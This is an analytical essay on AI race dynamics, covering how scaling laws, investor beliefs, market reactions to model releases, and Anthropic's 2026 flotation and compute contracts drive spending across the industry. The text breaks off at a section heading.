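# Race dynamics among AI developers: how one lab's moves raise investment and speed across the industry

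## What an AI race is and how money becomes faster progress

An AI race is a competition in which several developers try to build more capable artificial intelligence than one another, and being early brings an advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define a technological race as one where the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. They add that an AI race may have no endpoint, and that firms may simply compete to stay ahead for as long as a lead is valuable. "Race dynamics" is a looser term for the ways one developer's progress leads others to invest more, move faster or take less care.

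The main competitors are frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips is called capital expenditure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put total capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX in 2026 at up to $828 billion.

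People who worry about AI accidents care about pace because it takes time to find out what a new system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so policymakers who wait for proof may leave society exposed, while those who act early may choose rules that do not work. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", which makes every other AI risk more likely, because competition pushes firms to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Grey and Segerie emphasize prevention because societies usually make a technology safer by learning from its failures, and they cannot do that after a failure from which nobody recovers.

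Others welcome the speed. AI systems already help researchers design proteins for medical use, and in some simulated cases they diagnose more accurately than physicians do. If such tools save lives, some people would die because of a year's delay. Askell and colleagues also point out that a price war hurts the companies in it but helps their customers, and that patent races encourage innovation, though they duplicate effort. They worry about harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. As with pollution, competition does little to restrain that kind of harm and may make it worse.

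### What a frontier lab spends its money on

To build a model, staff and contractors first collect text, images and other material from the internet, then filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, engineers feed this material through a neural network, which is a program with a vast number of adjustable values. An algorithm changes those values whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less compute but a lot of skilled labour. Finally, the lab connects the model to other software, such as a chat interface, and releases it.

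The costs continue after release because the model uses chips each time it answers a user. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute per question than earlier models did.

Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A lab's research budget is much larger than the cost of any one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that algorithms generate) and other research. Final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and about 12% at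 Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

AI developers spend more on compute than on salaries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used press reports to break down Anthropic's expenses of roughly $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative, but even allowing for error, compute is well over half of the total. Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 2–6% for models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, while chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. The paper also found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

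### Why more spending has given more capable models

Labs accept these bills because the results have been fairly predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and compute increase. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that this let developers use results at one scale to form expectations about another, instead of relying on ad hoc assumptions. Someone deciding whether to finance a much larger model could now get a forecast of its error.

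The usual form of the relationship is

L = A / N^α

where L is the loss (a measure of how far the model's output falls from the target), N is the amount of a resource such as compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The exponent α determines how much an extra dollar achieves, and it is small. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, give a typical range of 0.05 to 0.10. With an exponent of 0.10, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. With 0.05 it takes about a million times. Succi and colleagues conclude that this way of making progress is unsustainable. They also grant that the exponent has stayed positive over a very wide range of sizes, so that more resources have continued to help.

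Loss is abstract, but test scores are closer to what a customer would notice. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from training compute, from techniques the whole field shares, and from the methods of particular companies. Ten times more compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% would then reach about 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and adds fewer points. For the larger models of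 the major developers, the estimate was lower, at 0.47, which would take the same model from 50% to only 61% with ten times the compute.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Shared improvements in technique over the same period were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues write that the importance of compute "helps explain the ongoing race to invest in compute infrastructure".

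The exact numbers are uncertain. Companies seldom disclose how much compute went into their proprietary models, so the study relied on outside estimates for several of the most important ones, although the pattern held when the researchers excluded those models. The main analysis also omits reasoning models, and since early 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Both still require chips, so money still matters, but training compute alone may no longer be a good measure of how much progress money buys. A large budget also doesn't guarantee a good model. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single company, some models were about 40 times more efficient than others at turning compute into test scores.

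### From one lab's move to a faster field

If every advance costs a multiple of the last one, a lab soon needs more money than it earns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes frontier labs planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. They depend on investors, lenders and fast-growing sales, and all of these respond to what other labs do. The causal chain runs like this:

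1. One lab makes a visible move: it ships a striking model, grows its sales quickly or buys much more compute.
2. Investors and rivals change their beliefs about what AI is worth, or rivals lose sales.
3. Some of them invest more than they would have, or sooner.
4. The money pays for more compute and more researchers.
5. Capabilities across the field improve faster.
6. Firms under pressure to keep up may take less care.

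Any of these steps can fail. A rival that loses customers has more reason to spend but less money to spend. If chip factories are already at full output, extra money may raise chip prices without producing many more chips. Some of the new compute will also go to serving customers, as about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending did in 2025, and that part does not directly speed up research. Whether racing makes firms less careful depends on how much they gain by being first. Askell and colleagues, who argue that competition can erode safety work, concede that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneer's research and market. Where that holds, firms have less reason to rush.

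### Four outcomes that the phrase runs together

When people say that a company is "fuelling the race", they may mean that total investment in AI has gone up, that models are coming out earlier, that developers are doing less safety testing or research, or that more organisations are competing. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose Lab A releases an impressive model and Lab B responds by ordering a $10 billion data centre that will open in three years. Investment has risen, but for now Lab B's next model still comes out on the planned date, after the planned tests, and no new company enters the field. Suppose instead that Lab B orders nothing, but cancels the last two months of testing on a finished model and launches it in April instead of June. Lab B has then released the model sooner without spending more. Or suppose some of Lab B's researchers leave to found Lab C, with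 money that investors would otherwise have given to Lab B. The field then has one more competitor and the same total investment.

A lab's safety effort can rise by one measure and fall by another. If a lab doubles its budget from $10 billion to $20 billion and raises safety spending from $500 million to $800 million, it does more safety work, but safety's share of the budget falls from 5% to 4%. If it also releases models twice as often, each model may get less testing. We therefore can't infer carelessness from a jump in capital expenditure, however large, or growth in total investment from a hurried launch.

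### Counterfactual effects and replaceability

Even when an outcome changes after a lab's move, the move may not have caused all of the change. The counterfactual effect of a move is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

Suppose a bakery opens on a busy street and sells 300 loaves a day. If its customers would otherwise have bought 250 of those loaves at the supermarket, the bakery adds only 50 loaves a day to what the neighbourhood buys. Now suppose a second baker wanted the same shop and would have opened an identical business three months later. Then the first baker adds 50 loaves a day for three months, and roughly nothing after that. Replaceability is the degree to which others would soon have done the same thing anyway. The more replaceable a firm is, the smaller and shorter-lived its counterfactual effect.

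These questions are harder to answer for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and infers that labs like OpenAI may have started the build-out but are not wholly responsible for it. That inference seems right, but a lab's share of the world's chips is a poor measure of its effect. If a cloud company built a data centre because OpenAI's success had alarmed its board, OpenAI is partly responsible for that data centre, even if it never uses it. On the other hand, OpenAI might have sped up the build-out by little more than six months if another firm would have released an equally popular chatbot six months later.

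Denain and Wu note that most research compute goes on finding out what works, so a competitor who learns the answer from a leading lab could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The leader's discoveries would then speed up its rivals, which makes its effect on the field larger. But rivals who follow that closely might soon have made the same discoveries themselves, which makes the leader easier to replace. If copying saves followers a lot of experimentation, they should be able to put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs than a frontier lab does. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide margins of error on each.

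## How one lab's visible success changes what investors and rivals believe

A company considering an AI product has to guess whether it will work and whether anyone will pay for it. When a competitor launches something similar, the company learns part of the answer without spending its own money. If the launch goes better than the company expected, it raises its estimate of the return on its own project and may go ahead with something it had put off. Lenders and venture capitalists can raise their estimates too, so the project may also become easier to finance.

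Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the revision:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the product is viable ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose an investor gives a new kind of AI product a 10% chance of being viable. Then a lab launches one and crowds of people try it. The investor thinks a viable product would draw a crowd 90% of the time, and a product with no future would do so 10% of the time, out of novelty. Out of 100 such products, ten would be viable, and nine of those would draw a crowd. Of the 90 with no future, nine would also draw a crowd. Half of the popular products would therefore be viable, so seeing the crowd raises the investor's estimate from 10% to 50%.

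The investor acts only if the new belief crosses a threshold. Suppose a competing product would cost $200 million to build and would bring in $1 billion if the idea is viable and nothing if it isn't. The investor breaks even at a probability of 20%. At 10% the project loses $100 million on average, and at 50% it gains $300 million, so a launch that moves the investor from 10% to 50% makes the project worth funding. The same launch changes the decision only for investors who started between about 3% and 20%, since those who started higher were already building and those who started lower still expect a loss.

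The 50% is a belief about the product, not about a second company's profits. If the first company has already signed up the best customers, a rival can become more confident that the product is viable but less confident that its own version would be worth making.

### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that it had more than a million users within six days. That was strong evidence that people wanted a chatbot, but weaker evidence that they would pay for one. In January 2023, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI hadn't yet figured out its business model and was losing a few cents on computing power each time someone used the chatbot.

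Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had issued a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had moved some teams onto AI products, according to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022). Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in early 2023, then started work on its Gemini models and merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

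What Google had learned is less clear. At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said that Google already had an internal chatbot when ChatGPT appeared but thought it too flawed to release, and that "in a different world" it would probably have launched "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* adds that he thought Google faced more "reputational risk" than OpenAI. He remembered being excited by the launch because he "knew the window had shifted".

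If Pichai is right, Google learned from ChatGPT mainly that the public would put up with an imperfect chatbot, and little about whether one could work. That would have removed a reason to wait and brought the release date forward, without necessarily changing anyone's view of how much to spend. His "few months" is also a rough guess at how much earlier Google launched because of OpenAI. But he was speaking three years afterwards, and any chief executive in his position would like people to think the company had been nearly ready.

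There is also reason to doubt that Google was as alarmed as "code red" suggests. Google went on trial in September 2023 for monopolising internet search. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), no witness at that trial testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines. A company defending itself against a monopoly charge has an incentive to point to new competitors, so the lack of such testimony suggests that Google expected the threat to come later, if at all. This had changed by the remedies hearing in April 2025, where the first witness put generative AI "front and center".

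### Microsoft was already negotiating

On 23 January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar" investment from Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) promised to spend more on specialised supercomputers for OpenAI's research. The dates suggest that ChatGPT's success did not prompt the deal, which was announced less than eight weeks after the chatbot's release.

Court evidence from May 2026 shows that Microsoft was preparing a large investment in April 2022, seven months before the launch. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, wrote in an internal email that month that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to the technology news site GeekWire. By October the two companies were in "advanced talks", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022), which cited a report by The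 Information. The Information also gave a commercial motive, saying that a deal could bring more business to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and keep OpenAI away from Amazon and Google. Documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing the deal, according to Fortune (2023), so the announcement was, if anything, slightly late.

Microsoft could move early because it knew more than the public did. It had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and in 2020 it had taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. The deal was still unsigned when ChatGPT launched, so the launch may have affected its size, its terms or the odds that it went through. The newsletter Newcomer wrote soon afterwards that OpenAI's appeal had "only exploded" since October. It is reasonable to infer that ChatGPT made Microsoft pay more, but none of these accounts establishes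 it.

OpenAI's valuation is also inconclusive, because reports imply different estimates of how much it rose. Early in January, investors were discussing a sale of existing shares that valued the company at about $29 billion, which Fortune (2023) described as more than double its previous value. But SiliconANGLE reported a value of nearly $20 billion in a 2021 share sale, which would mean a rise of about 50%. The $29 billion reported by Semafor also includes the new investment. If that means the full $10 billion, the company was worth about $19 billion without it, close to SiliconANGLE's figure for 2021.

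The trial also gives some idea of how confident Microsoft needed to be. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on about $13 billion of investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, and we ignore the years of waiting, Microsoft needed a 14% chance of hitting the target to break even on average. A board could have agreed to that bet without seeing ChatGPT. Some of the computing power was also not new. Nadella said that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams.

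### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

A striking model can also lead investors to expect less spending. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how share prices moved after two Chinese labs released models close to the frontier.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek reported that training the base model cost about $5.6 million. Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts later doubted some of the company's claims.

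Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 ranked third on a broad index of AI capabilities, but running all the tests in that index with K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was about half as fast.

Taboga measured price changes from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last:

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
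| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |

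The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but after R1 the losses were mainly among chipmakers. Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about how to produce AI. If a lab could train and run a frontier model for a fraction of the usual cost, the world would need fewer chips than they had assumed. K3 came with no such claim. It added one more competitor at the going price, and the companies whose shares fell furthest were Chinese labs selling similar models. Alibaba also develops AI models, but it has many other businesses, and its shares barely moved. Futures contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, though few people trade them and their prices may not mean much.

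This explanation fits the table, but others might too. Both windows fell in an earnings season, when companies report their profits. In July 2026 investors were also marking down semiconductor shares for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga did not try to separate these influences. He warns against treating the falls even as upper limits on the models' effect, because other news may have pushed prices up and hidden part of it.

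If investors sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected the world to buy fewer chips, they were wrong. Taboga puts Nvidia's revenue at $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Chip demand depends on both how many tokens people use and how much computing each token takes. A method that cuts the computing per token to a tenth reduces chip demand only if people use less than ten times as many tokens. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to hundreds of models, weekly usage rose about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading US labs fell from 64% to 23%, but usage of those models still grew nearly fortyfold.

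Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, meaning the tendency for people to use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show whether R1 raised or lowered chip demand. Labs were already planning large data centres, and the growth of reasoning models and of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, would have increased token use anyway.

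Events moved faster after K3. Within days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the capability index, and Google released new models too. Frontier models take longer than a few days to train, so K3 can't have caused the investment behind these models, though it may have affected when they came out. Some commentators suspect that US labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

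### Share prices around 29 frontier releases

One or two launches can easily coincide with other news. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked for a pattern across many launches. They built a weekly index of growth in tokens, spending and users from OpenRouter's records for January 2024 to April 2026, which cover about 2% of the world's AI use. For each company on the US stock market, they estimated how closely its share price had followed this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for market-wide movements. They then ranked the companies by this "AI beta" and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers.

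In the five trading days after a frontier release, the top fifth of shares beat the bottom fifth by 1.7 percentage points. If releases had no effect, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. After Borri and colleagues adjusted for familiar patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had weaker effects.

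Over the longer period from five days before a frontier release to ten days after, the gap reached about 3.5 points. Part of the gap opened before the release, perhaps because traders had heard rumours or because labs tended to release models when AI shares were already rising. Companies with high AI betas also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34 points a week, so investors were revising their views of AI for other reasons too.

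The result is decent evidence that frontier releases give investors new information, but it doesn't show that investors became more eager to fund AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded during the study, and the companies with high AI betas are a mixed group. AppLovin, which helps makers of mobile apps advertise, has the highest, and the travel company Expedia is also near the top, while the chipmaker AMD is near the bottom. The gap also compares two groups of companies, so it could widen while both were falling.

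A rise in a company's share price does not directly fund investment. When someone buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the seller, not to Nvidia. A higher price can still lead to more investment, because the company can raise more money by issuing new shares, and managers at other companies may take the price as a sign that traders have noticed demand the managers had missed. A firm that makes cooling equipment for data centres, for example, might expand its factory because Nvidia's shares had gone up. Neither Taboga nor Borri and colleagues tested whether companies changed their spending in this way.

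A company's share price can rise even when investors expect it to spend less. Meta, which buys AI chips in huge quantities, gained 1.9% over the same period that Nvidia lost 17%. One plausible reason is that investors expected Meta's costs to fall.

### When the news leaves spending unchanged or lowers it

Rival labs often learn less from a launch than investors do, because they run similar experiments and have unreleased models, as Google did in 2022. A venture capitalist who has only seen public products may go from 10% to 50% confident on the day of a launch, while a rival's research director may already have been at 80%. I therefore expect a visible success to affect the race more by increasing investment than by changing what rival engineers believe is possible, although it can also change a rival's view of what the public will accept, as it did at Google.

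Investors may also discount the news. In the earlier example, suppose the investor thinks there is a 50% chance that the reported crowd is hype that would have appeared whether or not the product was viable. The evidence is then only about 1.7 times as likely if the product is viable as if it isn't, and the investor's belief rises from 10% to 16%, still below the 20% needed to go ahead. DeepSeek's low costs were mostly self-reported, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply a week after R1's release, once outside analyses and figures on its popularity had circulated.

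Repetition also weakens the effect. Evidence as strong as the first crowd would raise the investor's estimate from 50% to 90%, and equally strong evidence after that would add less than nine points. By then, anyone with a 20% threshold for building has already decided to build.

Finally, one lab's success can make similar projects look worse. An investor considering Zhipu AI in July 2026 learned from K3 that Zhipu had a stronger competitor than before. A company whose shares have just lost a third of their value also raises less money from each new share it sells. Moonshot's prospects improved, and within days of the release it was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

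## How fast-growing sales finance more computing, for the lab and for others

A lab with fast-growing sales can raise much more money than it earns. Investors often value a young company at a multiple of its annual revenue because it has little profit to go by, so each extra dollar of sales can add many dollars to its valuation. At a higher valuation, the lab gets more cash for selling the same stake, and lenders will lend it more. It uses the money to sign multi-year compute contracts. Cloud companies and chipmakers build data centres and factories to fulfil those contracts, and other labs may use some of the new capacity. The first lab can then serve more customers and train better models, which may raise its sales again.

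Suppose investors value a lab at 25 times revenue. With annual sales of $10 billion, it is worth $250 billion, and selling a 5% stake raises $12.5 billion. If sales rise to $20 billion, the lab is worth $500 billion and a 5% stake raises $25 billion. The extra $12.5 billion is more than the rise in sales, and the lab can raise it without having made a profit. But if investors halve the multiple while sales double, a 5% stake raises no more than before. The amount a lab can raise for computing therefore depends on investors' expectations as well as on its sales.

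### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

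Most of the money for expansion came from investors. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, while one funding round in late May raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds of the flotation at $93.5 billion. About $81 billion of that came from the base offering, and the rest from 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Existing shareholders received about $1.96 billion, and Anthropic received about $91.6 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, so it received about $118 billion from the two sales, before fees.

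The valuation rose roughly in line with sales. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.49 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 a share* (2026). That is 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue (the quarter's revenue times four), while the May valuation was 21 times annualized second-quarter revenue. Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, but then AI shares fell. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself in November, which would have raised about $40 billion more at $2 trillion.

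Sales also help the lab get other kinds of funding. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The chip designer Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, a form of debt. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

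### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Luo (2026), in the Shanghai Securities News report *史上最大IPO募资加码AI 北美科技巨头“狂飙”资本开支*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026, about 55% of revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives figures that add up to $12.1 billion. The lower total fits better with Tully's figure of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, because the higher one would mean that Anthropic spent $6.5 billion in the first quarter and then cut back while its sales more than doubled.

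Its promises for the future are much larger. From the October filing, Luo counted at least $657 billion in eight long-term contracts, the last of which ends in 2045:

| Supplier | Contracts with Anthropic | Bought Anthropic shares in the private sale of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Yes |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | No |
| Google | $114.5 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | No, but already a shareholder |
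| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Yes |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | No |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | No |
| AMD | at least $20 billion | Yes |

Anthropic is paying its competitors to build data centres. SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which together account for nearly 60% of the total, all develop their own AI models.

The total kept rising as Anthropic updated its filing. On 2 November, its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. By 10 November, the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had told investors it would spend $180 billion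 on renting servers through 2029, according to the newsletter writer Parekh's *AI* (2026). The two figures cover different periods, but Anthropic's plans still appear to have grown enormously as its sales took off.

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic could easily pay that from the $146.6 billion that Nolan reports it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the flotation. But $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. In the third quarter its revenue was running at $68 billion a year, and it also has to pay staff and other costs. To meet the later bills, it needs much higher sales or more money from investors.

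In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, according to EconoTimes. If it buys too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Even with this caution, there is about a one in ten chance that growth will be lower than planned, if the forecasts are accurate.

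### How the contracts reach other companies' budgets

Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because it mostly rented its computing. When a cloud company builds a data centre for Anthropic, the construction cost appears in the cloud company's accounts and the rent appears in Anthropic's, so adding the two would count the same data centre twice.

The largest builders raised their plans during 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares their forecasts for the year:

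| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October forecasts add up to $720–740 billion. The earlier total of up to $828 billion also includes SpaceX. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year before.

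Anthropic's contracts can explain only a modest part of this spending. Its agreements with Amazon and Google in Luo's table total $224.5 billion. Parekh describes the agreements with these two companies as running for roughly ten years, so the average would be about $22 billion a year. Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend at least $415 billion in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, since a cloud company pays for construction before its customers pay for the computing, but most of that building must be for other customers and for the companies themselves. The October filing did not visibly raise spending plans for 2026 either. The forecasts had already reached $720–745 billion in July, and the top of the range was slightly lower three days after Anthropic filed. Any response to the filing would more likely appear in plans for 2027.

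Executives at these companies argue that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Luo reports that Sundar Pichai of Google has said so repeatedly about shifts to a new computing platform. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the race a matter of survival and said that missing the next platform would cost more than the investment.

This can justify building data centres even when they probably won't be needed. Suppose a company would lose $25 billion by building ones that turn out to be unnecessary, and would miss $200 billion of profit by failing to build ones it needed. Building is worthwhile on average if the chance of needing them is above 25 ÷ (25 + 200), or about 11%. That threshold depends heavily on the missed profit, which nobody can measure in advance. Executives who want shareholders to accept high spending also have a reason to overstate that profit.

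### Deals on the day Anthropic filed

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic filed for its IPO, SpaceX secured $40 billion in debt financing to lease AI chips, and Meta said it would seek up to $95 billion for its AI build-out. *Anthropic IPO leads AI's $235 billion dealmaking blitz* (Primack, 2026) adds these to the $100 billion Anthropic was expected to seek. Primack does not claim that one deal caused another.

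Neither deal was a reaction to that day's document, because a company can't arrange financing on this scale in a few hours. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June, so Meta and SpaceX could have planned around the flotation. Either company might have wanted to reach investors before Anthropic raised money from them. But Meta's timing was most likely a coincidence, because it needed outside funding anyway. According to Luo, Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter even though its free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) had turned negative.

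SpaceX's deal may be more closely connected to Anthropic. SpaceX has contracts worth $120.5 billion with Anthropic, so some of the chips it is leasing may be for Anthropic's use. In that case, SpaceX was supplying a customer rather than responding to a competitor, but Anthropic's growth would still have contributed to the investment.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend $10 billion on that company's cloud. If providing the service costs the cloud company $6 billion, it has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion. It can also report $10 billion of sales.

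This can make sense for both sides, just as a landlord might accept shares in a new business as rent. It can also finance projects that other investors would refuse. Even if the cloud company thinks the $10 billion in shares is worth only $7 billion, it comes out $1 billion ahead because it also profits on the service. An ordinary investor with the same estimate wouldn't buy the shares at that price. Circular financing therefore adds most to the race when a supplier's profit margin is high and other investors are doubtful.

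Anthropic sold shares privately to Google, Microsoft, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Micron, and TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies. Several of these buyers are selling Anthropic compute directly, and others make parts of the machines it uses. The shares carry almost no voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the suppliers gained a financial interest in Anthropic's growth but little control over the company.

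Their $26 billion was 22% of what Anthropic raised in November. Together with Broadcom's $42 billion of notes and Google's $30 billion of conditional funding, it would cover only about 11% of Anthropic's compute commitments. Customers also paid Anthropic nearly twice what it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, if Luo's figure is right. Circular financing has made Anthropic's expansion easier but can't account for most of it.

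This arrangement does concentrate losses. If the lab in the example fails, the cloud company's shares in it become worthless, and the cloud company also loses a customer. A bank that sees $10 billion of new cloud sales might also lend money for another data centre without realising that the cloud company funded those sales itself.

### When one lab's purchase leaves others short

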